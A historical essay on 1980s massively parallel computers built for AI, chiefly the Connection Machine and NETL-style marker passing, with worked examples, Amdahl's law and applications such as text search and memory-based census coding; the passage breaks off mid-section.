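# Massively Parallel Computers as a Route to Machine Intelligence in the 1980s

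## Why some AI researchers around 1980 wanted parallel machines

A massively parallel computer has hundreds, thousands or more processors that work on one problem at the same time. In the 1980s several projects built such computers in the hope of making artificial intelligence (AI) practical. The best known are the Connection Machine, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and reached 65,536 processors, and Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a national effort built around logic programming. A logic program is a set of logical statements, and the computer runs it by drawing inferences from them. Because of the kinds of programs AI researchers were writing at the time, the designers thought ordinary computers were far too slow for AI, and some thought they were the wrong kind of machine.

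### Programs made of rules and facts

During the 1970s many AI researchers shifted their focus from clever search methods to stored knowledge. In *An Overview of Expert Systems*, a survey for NASA, Gevarter (1982) explained that search methods could handle games and toy problems, but in real problems the number of possibilities grew too quickly, and knowledge of the subject turned out to matter more than the search method. This shift led to the expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as rules and facts and applies a general reasoning procedure to them. Programmers interviewed the specialist for weeks or months to get the rules, and most systems held several hundred rules.

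One of the most successful rule-based programs was R1, which was already in regular use at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation when McDermott (1980) described it in *R1*. R1 took a customer's order for a VAX computer, added any missing parts and worked out where each part should go. It had 772 hand-written rules and a database of 420 components. One rule, roughly, assigned a two-port disk drive to two controllers if the drive had no controller, two of the right type were free, and their capacity was known. On 50 test orders, R1 averaged 1,056 rule applications and about two and a half minutes of processor time per order.

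R1 was a production system, a program of if-then rules that the computer repeatedly matches against a store of facts. In *Rete*, Forgy (1982) described how the computer finds every rule whose "if" part fits the current facts, picks one, carries out its "then" part (which usually changes the facts), and starts again. The first step takes the most time. With 1,000 conditions and 500 facts, a program that compares every condition with every fact makes half a million comparisons before it can apply a single rule, and doubling both numbers quadruples the work. Forgy reported that some systems spent more than nine-tenths of their running time on matching.

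Forgy's own remedy, the Rete algorithm, needed no new hardware. Few facts change from one cycle to the next, so the algorithm keeps a list of the facts that satisfy each condition and updates the lists only when a fact is added or removed. It also runs each shared test once for all the rules that use it. McDermott noted that with this method the time per cycle, about 150 milliseconds for R1, was essentially independent of the number of rules and facts. For production systems, then, a better algorithm had already solved much of the problem of programs slowing down as they gained knowledge.

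The complaint was stronger for the other common way of storing knowledge, the semantic network. This is a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose labelled links are relations between them. One link might record that a crab apple is a kind of apple, and another that apples are red. A program can follow these links to infer that crab apples are red, so nobody needs to store that fact. But a program that must find all the red things in the network may have to follow every link, one at a time, and this takes longer with each fact added.

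Marker passing is a way to search a network of facts without following its links one at a time. The AI researcher Ross Quillian proposed it in 1968, and Scott Fahlman developed it in the late 1970s. To find red things, the computer marks the node "red". All the links then pass the mark on at once, first to things recorded as red, such as apples and cherries, and then to kinds of apple and cherry. The mark stops at any node that has a different colour recorded. The number of steps depends on the longest chain of links, not the number of nodes, so searching a network of a million facts might take hardly longer than searching one of a thousand. An ordinary computer gains nothing from this method, because its single processor has to move the marks one at a time. The method is faster only if each node has some processing power of its own.

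In *The Connection Machine* (1981), W. Daniel Hillis, then at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, argued for new hardware because AI programs "become slow as they become smart". Programs used a few hundred facts and already took minutes over decisions needed in seconds. Researchers wanted programs to use a few million facts, and Hillis wrote that these would take years. If running time grew in proportion to the number of facts, a decision that took five minutes would take about five weeks with ten thousand times as many facts. That would still be far too slow, but reaching years requires running time to grow faster than the number of facts, as it does in naive matching but not with the Rete algorithm.

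Not everyone thought machines were the main problem. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a pioneer of expert systems, had written in 1980 that "applied AI is machine limited", and Gevarter quoted the remark with approval. But Gevarter also quoted Feigenbaum in 1982 calling the acquisition of knowledge the critical bottleneck, and treated this as the more serious problem. A faster machine could search a million facts, but people had to write them down first. R1 gained most of its 480 configuration rules in two stages of development, each about four months long. At that pace, writing a million rules would take well over a thousand years.

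### The von Neumann bottleneck

Nearly all computers in 1980 used the von Neumann architecture, which keeps the processor separate from the memory and moves data between the two. In a 1977 lecture, John Backus, who had led the creation of the programming language Fortran, described the computer as a processor, a memory and a tube between them that carries one word of data at a time (reproduced in Wordyard, 2007). He called the tube, the architecture's weak point, the von Neumann bottleneck.

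Backus (1982), in *Function-level computing*, illustrated the bottleneck between memory and processor with a shop bill. The prices are 1, 2 and 3 and the quantities are 4, 5 and 6, so the total is 1×4 + 2×5 + 3×6 = 32. A conventional program fetches a price and a quantity, multiplies them, adds the product to a running total and repeats. All six numbers pass from memory to the processor one at a time, although the three multiplications are independent and could happen at the same time. A bill with ten thousand items would require fetching twenty thousand numbers this way.

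Backus was mainly worried about the cost of software, and he proposed a new style of programming to reduce it. In *Random Remarks on "Can programming be liberated from the von Neumann style?"* (1978), John McCarthy objected that a new style would not by itself remove the bottleneck. He argued that programmers could write parallel programs in either style, and that parallelism would remove the bottleneck, which was the useful point for hardware designers.

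In *Metalogic machines*, a retrospective on the Fifth Generation project, Ringwood observed that AI work on rules and networks consists mostly of irregular memory access, with little arithmetic in between, while manufacturers had tuned their computers for numerical calculation. People regularly cited this mismatch to justify special machines for AI. Ringwood was somewhat sympathetic but did not vouch for their arguments, which he thought need not be compelling or even consistent.

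Hillis also argued that conventional computers waste silicon. Most of it is memory, and the processor uses only a few memory locations at any moment. A bigger memory leaves a larger share of the machine idle. He therefore wanted to put the processing into the memory, giving each piece of data its own small processor.

Falling chip prices made parallel machines practical to consider. In 1967 Hillis's laboratory had bought a memory of 256,000 words at about two dollars a word. By 1981 the same amount of semiconductor memory cost a hundredth as much, and Hillis estimated that a simple processor with a little memory attached cost about as much as one word had in 1967. Meanwhile, single processors were approaching a physical speed limit. A signal needs about a nanosecond to cross a computer that fits in a six-inch cube. A machine with a one-nanosecond cycle would be less than a hundred times faster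 than those already on sale, but Hillis wanted one thousands of times faster. *The Efficiency of Parallel Processing*, an article on supercomputers, gave much the same reasons for the wider interest in parallel machines: large-scale chips had made it feasible to test the idea, and the approaching limits of single processors had made it necessary.

Parallel computers and special hardware for AI both existed before 1980. ILLIAC IV, which the textbook account *Historical Perspective* calls the first large-scale multiprocessor, used 64 processors for scientific calculation in the 1970s. Lisp machines, which MIT researchers began building in 1973 and companies were selling by the early 1980s, were workstations with special circuits for Lisp, the main programming language of AI. On a conventional computer, adding two numbers in Lisp could take five times as long as the addition itself, because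 the program first had to check that they were numbers. A Lisp machine made the check while it added, but it still had only one processor and one path to memory. Researchers on the projects of the 1980s wanted to do the kind of work people did on Lisp machines, but with as many processors as ILLIAC IV or far more.

### One instruction or many

A designer with thousands of processors has to decide how to control them. In a SIMD machine (single instruction, multiple data), all processors carry out the same instruction at once, each on its own data. This suits Backus's bill, because each processor can hold one price and one quantity, and when a central controller broadcasts "multiply", all the products are ready at the same moment. It also suits a search for red things, where each processor holds one object and the controller broadcasts an instruction to mark the object if it is red.

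In a MIMD (multiple instruction, multiple data) machine, each processor runs its own program. Four processors could run four copies of R1 on four customers' orders. One could place a disk drive while another checked for a missing cable, without either waiting for the other.

SIMD machines are cheaper to build than MIMD machines. *Historical Perspective* quotes the builders of ILLIAC IV, who chose SIMD because a full multiprocessor cost too much. Sharing a single control unit saved money, and they hoped it would not lose much power. But SIMD wastes time when different data need different procedures. If red objects need one procedure and green objects another, the controller has to broadcast both in turn, and each group of processors sits idle during the other's. A MIMD machine avoids that waste, but every processor needs its own control circuits and its own copy of the program, and the programmer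 has to synchronize the processors.

### Amdahl's law

Whichever way the designer decides, some of the work will not divide. Amdahl (1967), a paper by the IBM computer designer Gene Amdahl, contains the classic form of this objection, though the formula now called Amdahl's law came later. Let *s* be the fraction of a job that has to run serially, one step after another, and let *N* be the number of processors that share the rest. Then

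speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

If a job takes 100 minutes on one processor and 5 of those minutes must run serially, a hundred processors cut the other 95 minutes to just under one. The job then takes about 6 minutes, a speed-up of 17. A thousand processors give a speed-up of 19.6, and 65,536 give 19.99. No number of processors can take it past 20, because the 5 serial minutes stay the same.

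Amdahl estimated that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs went on managing data. He thought that special-purpose use might halve this share but would be very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Because this work appeared to be inherently sequential, it limited the gain from parallelism to five to seven times. Irregular problems would reduce the gain further. Amdahl also compared three designs with about the same amount of hardware. In the range where he expected real programs to fall, the slowest was the SIMD machine, which had 32 arithmetic units under a single stream of instructions.

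The law limits how much a parallel machine can speed up a production system. If matching takes nine-tenths of the running time and the machine speeds up nothing else, the whole program can run at most ten times faster. Rete reduces the possible gain further, because it shortens matching on an ordinary computer and so leaves less time for extra processors to save.

Amdahl's argument applies to a job of fixed size, but Hillis wanted to work on larger ones. In a caption to a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel noted that larger problems can make the serial part negligible. Suppose a program needs 5 seconds to read a question and print the answer, and 95 seconds to search its facts. With a hundred times as many facts, the search takes 9,500 seconds and the rest still takes 5, so the maximum speedup from parallel hardware rises from 20 times to about 1,900 times. Massive parallelism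 made sense for AI if programs were going to hold far more knowledge and if the work other than searching did not grow with it. In 1981 nobody had a program with a million facts on which to test either condition.

### What "hardware first" could mean

People who argued that AI should begin with better hardware could mean three different things, and each 1980s project is a test case for all three.

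The speed claim is that slow hardware was holding AI programs back, so faster machines were necessary. Those machines did not have to be parallel. A serial computer a thousand times faster would also have worked, but nobody knew how to build one. Hillis's arithmetic supports the claim for semantic networks, while Rete and the labour of writing rules both count against it. The test is whether programs that had been too slow to be useful became useful on the new machine, or only gave the same answers sooner.

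The stronger architecture claim is that intelligence needs a machine whose parallel structure matches the structure of knowledge or thought. Hillis's 1981 design leans toward this claim because its processors were to be linked in the same pattern as the concepts in the network. He later added a comparison with the brain. A fair test of the claim would compare such a machine with an ordinary computer of the same price and date. Ringwood recalled a warning from designers who had built special hardware for the programming language Smalltalk that every idea was clever and sped up some particular operation, but none significantly improved overall performance.

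The third claim, the substitution claim, is that enough computing power and stored data can replace knowledge written by hand. It is the only one of the three that would remove Feigenbaum's bottleneck, and around 1980 it was the least developed. Hillis proposed a faster way to search networks that were still built by hand. A few programs had begun to derive rules from examples. Meta-DENDRAL, which Gevarter described, used molecules of known structure to derive good rules for interpreting chemical measurements. But Gevarter did not expect even the beginnings of systems that could build their knowledge from text, with some human help, until around 2000. To support the substitution claim, a program on a 1980s machine would have to do well with plenty of data and few hand-written rules, and do better as the data grew.

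## The Connection Machine: from a knowledge-retrieval memory to 65,536 processors

Scott Fahlman proposed hardware for marker passing before Hillis did, and Hillis's 1981 memo credited Fahlman's doctoral thesis with helping to start him thinking about the problem. The thesis, *A System for Representing and Using Real-World Knowledge* (1977), described a computer that would store everyday knowledge in a network of tiny processors. MIT Press published a slightly edited version in 1979 as *NETL, a system for representing and using real-world knowledge*. Fahlman used the name NETL for his way of writing knowledge down as a network, and later for the whole design.

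### How NETL answered a question

Fahlman's standard example was an elephant named Clyde. A person who hears that Clyde is an elephant knows at once, without being told, what colour he is, how many legs he has and whether he would make a good pet in a small third-floor apartment. A computer has to deduce these things by searching through facts about elephants, mammals and animals.

Many researchers hoped to shorten the search with procedures that steered it towards the facts most likely to matter. Fahlman doubted that anyone could write enough of them, because at any moment a program is likely to need some rarely used fact. An elephant's wrinkles, for example, are usually a minor feature, but they matter to someone removing a tick from one. Fahlman preferred to search everything and make the search fast.

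In his design each concept has a node unit, a simple device that can hold about a dozen one-bit markers. Each relation has a link unit, wired to the nodes it connects. An ordinary serial computer, the controller, broadcasts commands to all of them at once. To find Clyde's colour, it sets marker 1 on the Clyde node. It then orders every "is a kind of" link whose lower node has marker 1 to set marker 1 on its upper node. The marker reaches "elephant" after one step and "mammal" after two. The controller repeats the order until no link responds. It then orders every "colour of" link attached to a marked node to mark the colour at its other end, and the node for grey reports back.

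If the longest chain above Clyde has ten links, the search takes about a dozen commands. Fahlman pointed out that a tree of knowledge five or ten links deep could contain millions of nodes, so the possible speed-up was very large. Ten ordinary processors would make the search at most ten times faster, and usually less than that, because they would compete for the same memory.

The method also handles overlapping categories well. Clyde might be a circus performer and a veteran of the Punic Wars as well as an elephant, and each of these categories has categories above it. A serial program must explore them one at a time, while the markers move up every branch at once. To find the things that belong to two categories, the controller spreads marker 1 from one and marker 2 from the other, then instructs every node with both to set marker 3. Fahlman thought that finding the overlap of large sets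 was the key operation in using knowledge. On a serial machine, it usually takes time proportional to the size of the sets.

Links can work at the same time only if each has its own private connection to its nodes. NETL therefore stored its knowledge in its wiring and had to make a new connection to learn a fact. Fahlman thought a few new connections a second would be enough, since people do not seem to memorize facts any faster. He accepted that the machine might be prohibitively expensive with 1977 technology, and tested the design with a simulator on a conventional computer.

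### Where markers fail

Exceptions can produce wrong answers. Suppose that elephants are grey, royal elephants are white, and Clyde is a royal elephant. To find all the grey things, the controller marks "elephant" and lets the mark spread down to kinds of elephant and individual elephants, stopping wherever the network has a different colour. The mark correctly stops at "royal elephant" and never reaches Clyde. But if someone adds the fact that Clyde is an elephant, which already follows from the other facts, the mark has a direct path from "elephant" to Clyde. Clyde's own node has no colour to stop the mark, so the computer lists him as grey.

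Fahlman's rules allowed redundant links like this one to stay in the network. Fahlman, Touretzky and van Roggen (1981), in *Cancellation in a Parallel Semantic Network*, studied how exceptions interact with parallel marking and proposed a scheme they thought workable. Fahlman (1991) recalled in a Usenet post, *Re: NETL / Scott Fahlman*, that David Touretzky then wrote a doctoral thesis that gave inheritance with exceptions a firm logical basis. Hillis complained in his memo that many marker strategies were only rules of thumb and gave wrong answers in complicated cases. But his own sample program for finding red things used the simple stopping rule, so it would have made the same mistake about Clyde.

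Marker passing is unsuited to other questions because a marker is a single bit, which can show that a node belongs to a set but not where the mark came from. Hillis gave the example of finding every man who is his own father. If the controller marks every man and sends the marks along the links from child to father, every man with a son ends up marked, and nothing shows whether a mark came from the man himself or from his son. The controller could give each man a different marker, but with a dozen markers it could test only a dozen men at a time. The search would then take longer as the population grew, which is what marker passing was supposed to prevent. In database terms, markers can select items from a table but cannot join two tables.

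### The 1981 design

Hillis solved this by letting nodes send addresses as well as marks. An address identifies a single node, so a node that receives an address can store it, compare it with another or pass it on.

He planned a uniform array of about a million cells, each with a very simple processor and about 150 bits of storage. Wires run only between neighbouring cells, so messages between distant cells travel in short steps. A cell that receives a message addressed "up two and over five" can change the address to "up one and over five" and pass the message to the cell above. The destination cell looks up its own state and the message type in a table of rules. It may then change its state, store an address, do a little arithmetic or send more messages.

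A link in the network is therefore an address in memory, which the machine can change without rewiring. If the cell for John needs to connect to the cell for Mary but does not have its address, it sends a request that spreads from neighbour to neighbour and records the path back. Mary's cell replies with its address. John's cell then sends a cancellation, which travels twice as fast as the request, catches it and stops it spreading.

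Each cell can hold only three connections, but a concept such as "red" may have thousands. Hillis therefore represented each concept as a balanced binary tree of cells, in which every cell connects to one cell above it and two below. A concept with 1,000 links takes 999 cells, and a message can get from the top of the tree to any link in about ten steps. Most cells are used for links, so "one processor per concept", which became the usual description of the machine, is only loosely true.

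In Hillis's description, the programmer works with registers that hold whole collections of nodes, rather than with cells directly. A set register uses one bit in every node, and the nodes whose bit is on make up the set. With set registers alone, the machine can do what a marker-passing machine can do. A function register stores one address in every node. In a family tree, for example, it could hold the address of every person's father.

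Hillis's example program starts with a family tree that records only each person's sex and parents. The program then adds links from each person to both grandfathers. If Ann's parents are Bob and Carol, Bob's father is Dan, and Carol's father is Ed, the program links Ann to Dan and Ed.

1. The controller puts all the males into a set register, so the bit goes on at Bob, Dan and Ed.
2. Every male node writes its own address into function register F. The register stays empty at Ann and Carol.
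3. Every node sends the contents of F to its children, where they replace whatever F held. Ann's node now holds Bob's address, Bob's holds Dan's, and Carol's holds Ed's. Register F has become the function "father of".
4. Every node sends F to its children again. Ann's node receives Dan's address from Bob and Ed's address from Carol, and stores one of them, Dan's, in register G.
5. Every node adds a "grandfather" link to the address in its register G.
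6. The machine repeats steps 4 and 5 with the other address, which links Ann to Ed.

The program is eight instructions long and works on every family in the network at once. With markers, the controller could mark all the males and pass the marks down two generations, but the mark that reached Ann would show only that she has a grandfather. To find out who he is, the controller would have to start again with a separate marker for each man. Registers that hold addresses also solve the puzzle of the man who is his own father, because the machine can compare the address in F with the node's own.

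Hillis wrote that the Connection Machine was meant to be fast at a few operations that mattered for AI, not to be a general-purpose parallel computer. It would work alongside a conventional computer, which would read and write it like ordinary memory. He described it as designed for "symbol manipulation, not number crunching" and had no plans to look into numerical work. To test the idea, he proposed building 128K (131,072) cells, an eighth of the full design.

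### The comparison with the brain

Four years later Hillis was more ambitious. He had arrived at MIT expecting to become a neurobiologist, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Danny Hillis* (2008), and he began his doctoral thesis, also called *The Connection Machine*, with the hope of building a machine that could think. In the thesis, Hillis pointed out that a person can glance at Picasso's painting *The Watering Place* and say that it shows a group of people and horses. He estimated that the fastest computers would need many days for the same task. He admitted that part of the trouble was that nobody fully understood the algorithms of thinking. The other part was speed, and here he compared the computer with the brain:

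- The brain has about 10¹⁰ neurons, each able to switch at most 10³ times a second, which makes 10¹³ switching events a second.
- A large computer may have 10⁹ transistors, each able to switch 10⁹ times a second, which makes 10¹⁸.

Hillis wrote that this put the computer 10,000 times ahead of the brain, but his own figures, 10¹⁸ and 10¹³, put it 100,000 times ahead. The error does not affect his argument, which requires only that the computer be far ahead in theory and far behind in practice. He attributed the difference to the waste he had complained of in 1981, which he now quantified. Only the processor, two or three per cent of the silicon, stays busy.

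But the waste he described is too small to explain the difference. Hillis estimated that a large computer achieved less than a tenth of one per cent of its possible switching events. A tenth of one per cent of 10¹⁸ events is 10¹⁵, which is a hundred times his figure for the brain. The computer would match the brain only if it used one part in 100,000 of its capacity.

The total for the brain is also questionable because it counts each neuron as a single switch. A neuron receives signals through thousands of synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each synapse strengthens or weakens the signals that pass through it. If each of Hillis's 10¹⁰ neurons has 10,000 synapses and each synapse handles a thousand signals a second, the brain's total is 10¹⁷. That is 10,000 times his figure and 100 times the 10¹⁵ events he allowed a working computer. But most neurons fire far less often, and at ten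 signals a second the total is 10¹⁵, the same as the computer's. It is also unclear how many transistor events one synapse is worth. Either the brain or the computer can have the higher total depending on what one counts, so the calculation cannot show that computers already had the brain's power and were wasting it.

The comparison does support Hillis's weaker point that the brain must use many components at once because each one is slow. If a neuron switches at most a thousand times a second, a person who recognizes a horse in half a second can have used no more than 500 steps in a row. This is evidence that a parallel method for recognizing horses exists, but it doesn't show what the method is.

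Hillis's answer was to match the machine to the data. Each point in an image, each transistor in a simulated chip, or each concept in a semantic network would get its own processor. The pattern of connections would change with each problem, which gave the machine its name. This is a version of the architecture claim, but Hillis puts the structure in software, where it can match a circuit diagram as easily as a network of ideas.

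Hillis's main example was finding the shortest path between two points in a network of 10,000 points with about 100 links each. The starting point is labelled zero, and every other point repeatedly takes the smallest label among its neighbours and adds one, until a label reaches the other end. This takes about six steps on a machine with a processor for every point. A direct translation for a serial computer runs its inner loop several million times, and Hillis reported that one such search took about an hour on a VAX-11/750. He acknowledged that a good programmer would do better, for example by searching from both ends until the two searches meet. That method would usually follow only about ten thousand links, reducing the time from an hour to well under a minute. Much of the parallel machine's apparent advantage therefore came from comparing it with a slow serial program, as it did with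 production systems before the Rete algorithm.

### The CM-1

Construction was well under way when Hillis submitted the thesis in May 1985. The project had outgrown the laboratory at MIT, so Hillis and others founded Thinking Machines Corporation in 1983 to build the computer. According to *Architecture and Applications of the Connection Machine* (Tucker and Robertson, 1988), an article by two of the company's staff, the company had a prototype with 16,384 processors by the end of 1984, built with money from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the US military's research funding body. It demonstrated the full machine of 65,536 processors in November 1985 and put it on sale as the CM-1 in April 1986.

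Hillis first conceived the machine as MIMD, with each cell running its own program, but the CM-1 was SIMD, with all processors following a single stream of instructions. He chose SIMD mainly because it would have been hard to deliver separate instructions to every cell. Each CM-1 instruction was 96 bits long and specified only a very small operation. A machine with a million independent cells would need nearly 100 million bits of instructions at every step. Either every cell would need its own program memory, which was expensive, or the instructions would crowd the network that the cells needed for data.

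Hillis also thought the choice between SIMD and MIMD mattered less than it seemed. A SIMD machine can imitate a MIMD machine by storing a different program in each processor as data. The controller then broadcasts every kind of instruction in turn, and each processor carries out only the one it needs. Hillis noted that this slows the machine by no more than a constant factor. That factor can be large, because with fifty kinds of instruction, a processor may wait through forty-nine to carry out one.

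Each processor in the CM-1 handled one bit at a time and had 4,096 bits of memory, enough for 128 32-bit numbers. In one operation, which took 0.75 microseconds, it read two bits from memory and one from a small set of flags, combined them, and wrote one bit to memory and one to a flag. To add two 32-bit numbers, it added one pair of bits at a time from the right, as a person does on paper, and kept the carry in a flag. This took 24 microseconds. A flag could also make a processor ignore the current instruction, so the controller could order an addition only in the processors that held data about, say, a red object.

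Each processor was thousands of times slower than one built for speed, but the machine had 65,536 of them. If only the additions took time, it would do about 2,700 million a second. Hillis gave a peak of about 1,000 million, and Tucker and Robertson gave 2,000 million after allowing for overheads. The machine could reach any of these rates only when a program kept all the processors adding at once.

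The engineers put 16 processors on each chip, together with a router that passed messages to other chips. The full machine had 4,096 of these chips, each with four memory chips beside it, and filled a cube about 1.3 metres on a side.

The routers formed a 12-dimensional hypercube. In 1981 Hillis had thought this kind of network difficult or impossible to wire for a million cells, but it became practical with 4,096 routers, each shared by 16 processors. Every router had a 12-digit binary number, and a wire joined any two routers whose numbers differed in exactly one digit. A message reached its destination by correcting one digit at a time, so it needed at most twelve steps unless traffic held it up. Going from router 000000000000 to router 000001000100, for example, took two steps. When several messages needed the same wire, one went ahead and the others waited. Each router had space for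 seven waiting messages. If the space filled up, the router sent the surplus out on any free wire, even if that moved a message farther from its destination.

The network was the machine's weak point. Hillis wrote that designing it was the hardest technical problem, and that it accounted for most of the machine's cost, power use and wiring. He also published measures of how quickly the CM-1 could move data in different ways:

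| Movement of data in the CM-1 | Bits per second | Compared with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Between processors and their own memory | 200 billion | – |
| Between processors, in the pattern of a Fourier transform | 50 billion | 4 times slower |
| Between processors, to neighbours on a flat grid | 33 billion | 6 times slower |
| Between processors, in a typical pattern | 1 billion | 200 times slower |
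| Between processors, in the worst pattern | 32 million | about 6,000 times slower |

Hillis gave inconsistent figures for the typical communication pattern. Later in the thesis he calculated about 10 billion bits a second for messages to random destinations, which would make the network only 20 times slower than memory. The machine could read its whole memory in little more than a thousandth of a second, but at his earlier, lower figure it would need about a quarter of a second to send it all to other processors.

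This gap affected semantic networks more than most problems. Adding two numbers in a processor's own memory does not use the network at all, but a search for red things consists almost entirely of messages along links, and the concepts at the two ends of a link may be anywhere in the machine. The CM-1 also had a separate grid of wires connecting each processor to its four nearest neighbours, which was about six times faster than the routers for simple regular patterns. The grid suited pictures and physical simulations, but not the links between apples, fruit and colours.

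The CM-1 was still fast enough to be useful for retrieval, if the knowledge would fit. Hillis's trees need two cells for each link in the network, minus one for each concept. If each processor acts as one cell, 65,536 processors can hold about 10,000 concepts with 37,000 links. Hillis described a realistic store of common sense as hundreds of thousands of concepts and millions of links. A store with 200,000 concepts and 2 million links would need 3.8 million cells.

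The software could, however, divide each processor's memory among several "virtual processors" and repeat each instruction once for each of them. Hillis estimated that a cell needs just under 300 bits, so a CM-1 processor had room for about 13. The whole machine could therefore hold about 850,000 cells, still well short of 3.8 million, and each would run at about a thirteenth of the speed.

### The CM-2 and data parallelism

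Thinking Machines introduced the next model, the CM-2, in April 1987. It kept the 65,536 one-bit processors and the single stream of instructions. Tucker and Robertson reported that each processor had 65,536 bits of memory, 16 times as much as before, for a total of 512 megabytes. The company redesigned the routers so that they could combine messages on their way to the same destination, for instance by adding them. It also built a fast disk system, which the CM-1 had lacked.

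The most telling addition to the CM-2 was an optional set of floating-point chips, which do arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. Scientists and engineers need this arithmetic, but Hillis had noted in his thesis that it is rare in symbolic programs. One-bit processors do it very slowly. Each floating-point chip served 32 processors, and the chips made such calculations more than 20 times faster. On one favourable task, evaluating polynomials, the CM-2 did more than 20 billion floating-point operations a second, but the rate fell to about 5 billion when processors had to exchange data, as in multiplying large matrices. A full machine had 2,048 of these chips, so for numerical work it was closer to a computer with 2,048 fast processors than to one with 65,536 slow ones.

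The network improved much less. Sending a 32-bit message to an arbitrary processor took about 600 microseconds, while adding two numbers took about 26. Every processor could therefore have done about 23 additions in the time it took to follow one link.

The company's account of the machine had also changed. Tucker and Robertson presented it as a machine for data parallelism rather than a way to give each concept a processor. In data parallelism, one ordinary sequential program applies each operation to a large collection of data at once. They contrasted this with control parallelism, in which different parts of a program run at the same time on different processors. Programmers find control parallelism hard because they have to identify the independent parts and keep them in step, whereas data parallelism gives them only one sequence of instructions to follow.

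To total a shop bill, for instance, the processors first multiply price by quantity for all the items at once. Then they add the costs in pairs, add those totals in pairs, and so on. A bill with ten thousand items takes one round of multiplication and 14 rounds of addition. The version of Lisp that Hillis designed for the machine had a notation for each kind of step, alpha for applying an operation to every element and beta for combining the results. A participant in an interview published by the Computer History Museum (2024) pointed out that the same pattern underlies MapReduce, the method Google later used to process data on large numbers of computers.

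Data parallelism ended the machine's special connection with knowledge, since the data could be concepts, atoms in a metal or parts of an electronic circuit. Tucker and Robertson wrote that the machine was general-purpose and equally suited to numerical and symbolic work, the reverse of what Hillis had written about the 1981 design. Their list of applications included machine learning, computer vision, geophysics, fluid flow and graphics. The change made commercial sense and took advantage of what the hardware did best. It also weakened the machine's link to the architecture claim, since a computer's design owes little to the structure of thought if it is equally good for simulating fluids and reasoning with common sense.

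In 1991, Fahlman was surprised by how little NETL-style work anyone had done on the Connection Machine. He suspected that the current model was too small for it but large enough for many other useful tasks. That explanation fits the CM-1 better than the CM-2, which had room for about 14 million virtual cells at 300 bits each, several times as many as the common-sense network in Hillis's thesis would need. But these cells would have run about 200 times slower than physical processors. A round of full 32-bit messages among all of them would have taken roughly an eighth of a second, so a search of a few dozen rounds would have taken several seconds.

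Fahlman gave another reason for his own move to neural network research. He had tried to design a version of NETL that passed degrees of certainty instead of simple marks, but found such networks so hard to build by hand that the approach seemed unworkable. He came to believe that the system would have to learn from examples.

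## What AI programs did on the Connection Machine

In 1984 Hillis still described knowledge retrieval as the Connection Machine's original purpose, but said the machine seemed to suit a much larger class of problems. Evett, Spector and Hendler returned to that purpose in *Knowledge representation on the connection machine*, a 1989 supercomputing conference paper, but Fahlman's surprise two years later suggests that few others had.

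The best-documented AI programs on the Connection Machine stored documents or past cases instead of concepts and links. Each processor held one or more documents or cases, and the program compared a new item with all of them at once. The processors rarely needed to exchange messages, so the machine's slow network mattered little.

### Searching text

In *Parallel free-text search on the connection machine system* (1986), Stanfill and Kahle, who both worked at Thinking Machines, described a way to search large collections of documents exhaustively, which they said had not been feasible before. They applied for a patent on a method of this kind in June 1986. In that method, each processor stores documents, and a central computer broadcasts the search words one after another. Each processor adds points to its documents that contain the word, and the central computer then picks out the documents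 with the most points.

A reader looking for articles on how drought affects wheat prices might give "drought" 5 points, "wheat" 3 and "prices" 1. An article that mentions drought and wheat scores 8 and ranks above one that mentions wheat and prices, which scores 4. With a processor for every article, searching 65,000 articles takes no longer than searching 1,000.

Serial computers already had a good method for short searches, the inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. If "drought" appears in 200 articles out of 65,000, the computer reads only a list of 200 entries. The parallel method is more attractive when the search has many words. In relevance feedback, for example, the reader picks a useful article and the program looks for others that share its vocabulary. The search may then use hundreds of words, and a serial computer has to combine a list for each one.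 David Waltz, who directed AI research at Thinking Machines, associated Stanfill and Kahle's work with relevance feedback (Waltz, 1991, *Commercial Applications of Massively Parallel Supercomputers for the 90's*).

Stanfill later wrote in *Parallel Information Retrieval Algorithms* that machines like the CM-2 could give interactive access to tens, hundreds or even thousands of gigabytes of text. The largest CM-2 had 8 gigabytes of memory, so most of a collection that size would have had to stay on disk. He estimated his algorithms' performance from models of the machine and the searchers' workload.

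### Answering from stored examples

In 1986, Stanfill and Waltz introduced memory-based reasoning, which used the same kind of search to make decisions. A program stores many past cases with their outcomes, finds the ones most similar to a new case, and gives their answer. An early program, MBRtalk, pronounced English words this way. *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines* (Waltz, 1988) describes another that diagnosed patients by finding earlier patients with similar symptoms.

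The difficult part is measuring similarity. Suppose a program has to assign jobs to industries, and the entry on a new form is "the shoe industry". Two stored forms have the entries "shoe factory", classified as footwear, and "the oil industry", classified as petroleum. If the program just counts shared words, it will choose petroleum, because the new entry shares two words with "the oil industry" and only one with "shoe factory".

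Stanfill and Waltz fixed this by giving more weight to words that appear in fewer categories. The program finds what share of the stored cases containing a word falls into each category, squares the shares and adds them up. A word spread evenly over ten categories has a weight of 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, a word split equally between two has a weight of 0.5, and a word found in only one has a weight of 1. If "the" and "industry" each weigh 0.1 and "shoe" weighs 1, the footwear form scores 1 and the petroleum form 0.2.

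Each processor on the Connection Machine stores a case. The controller broadcasts the words of a new case one at a time, and every processor whose case contains the word adds that word's weight to a running score. The machine then finds the highest score. The programmer doesn't write rules about topics such as shoes or oil, because the weights come from counting.

The method can only copy earlier cases. Waltz acknowledged that the medical program ignored patients' histories and could not work out that a dose should depend on the patient's weight. If the most similar earlier patient weighed 60 kilograms and received 200 milligrams, the program would suggest 200 milligrams for a 90-kilogram patient.

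### Coding the census

The best test of memory-based reasoning came from the US Census Bureau. On the long form of the 1990 census, people described their work in their own words, and the Bureau had to assign each of about 22 million answers to one of 232 industries and one of 504 occupations. Coding them all by hand would have cost about $15 million. In one typical answer, an apprentice electrician at Essex Electric gave the industry as a photographic battery division and the duties as wiring machinery. The correct codes were "photographic equipment and supplies" and "electrician apprentices".

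The Bureau had spent about eight years developing an expert system, the Automated Industry and Occupation Coding System (AIOCS), for the job. It matched answers against phrases from the clerks' manuals, weighted the matches numerically, and had extra procedures for misspellings, synonyms and special cases. In 1990 the Bureau ran every answer through AIOCS and sent the ones the system could not code reliably to more than five hundred clerks in Kansas City.

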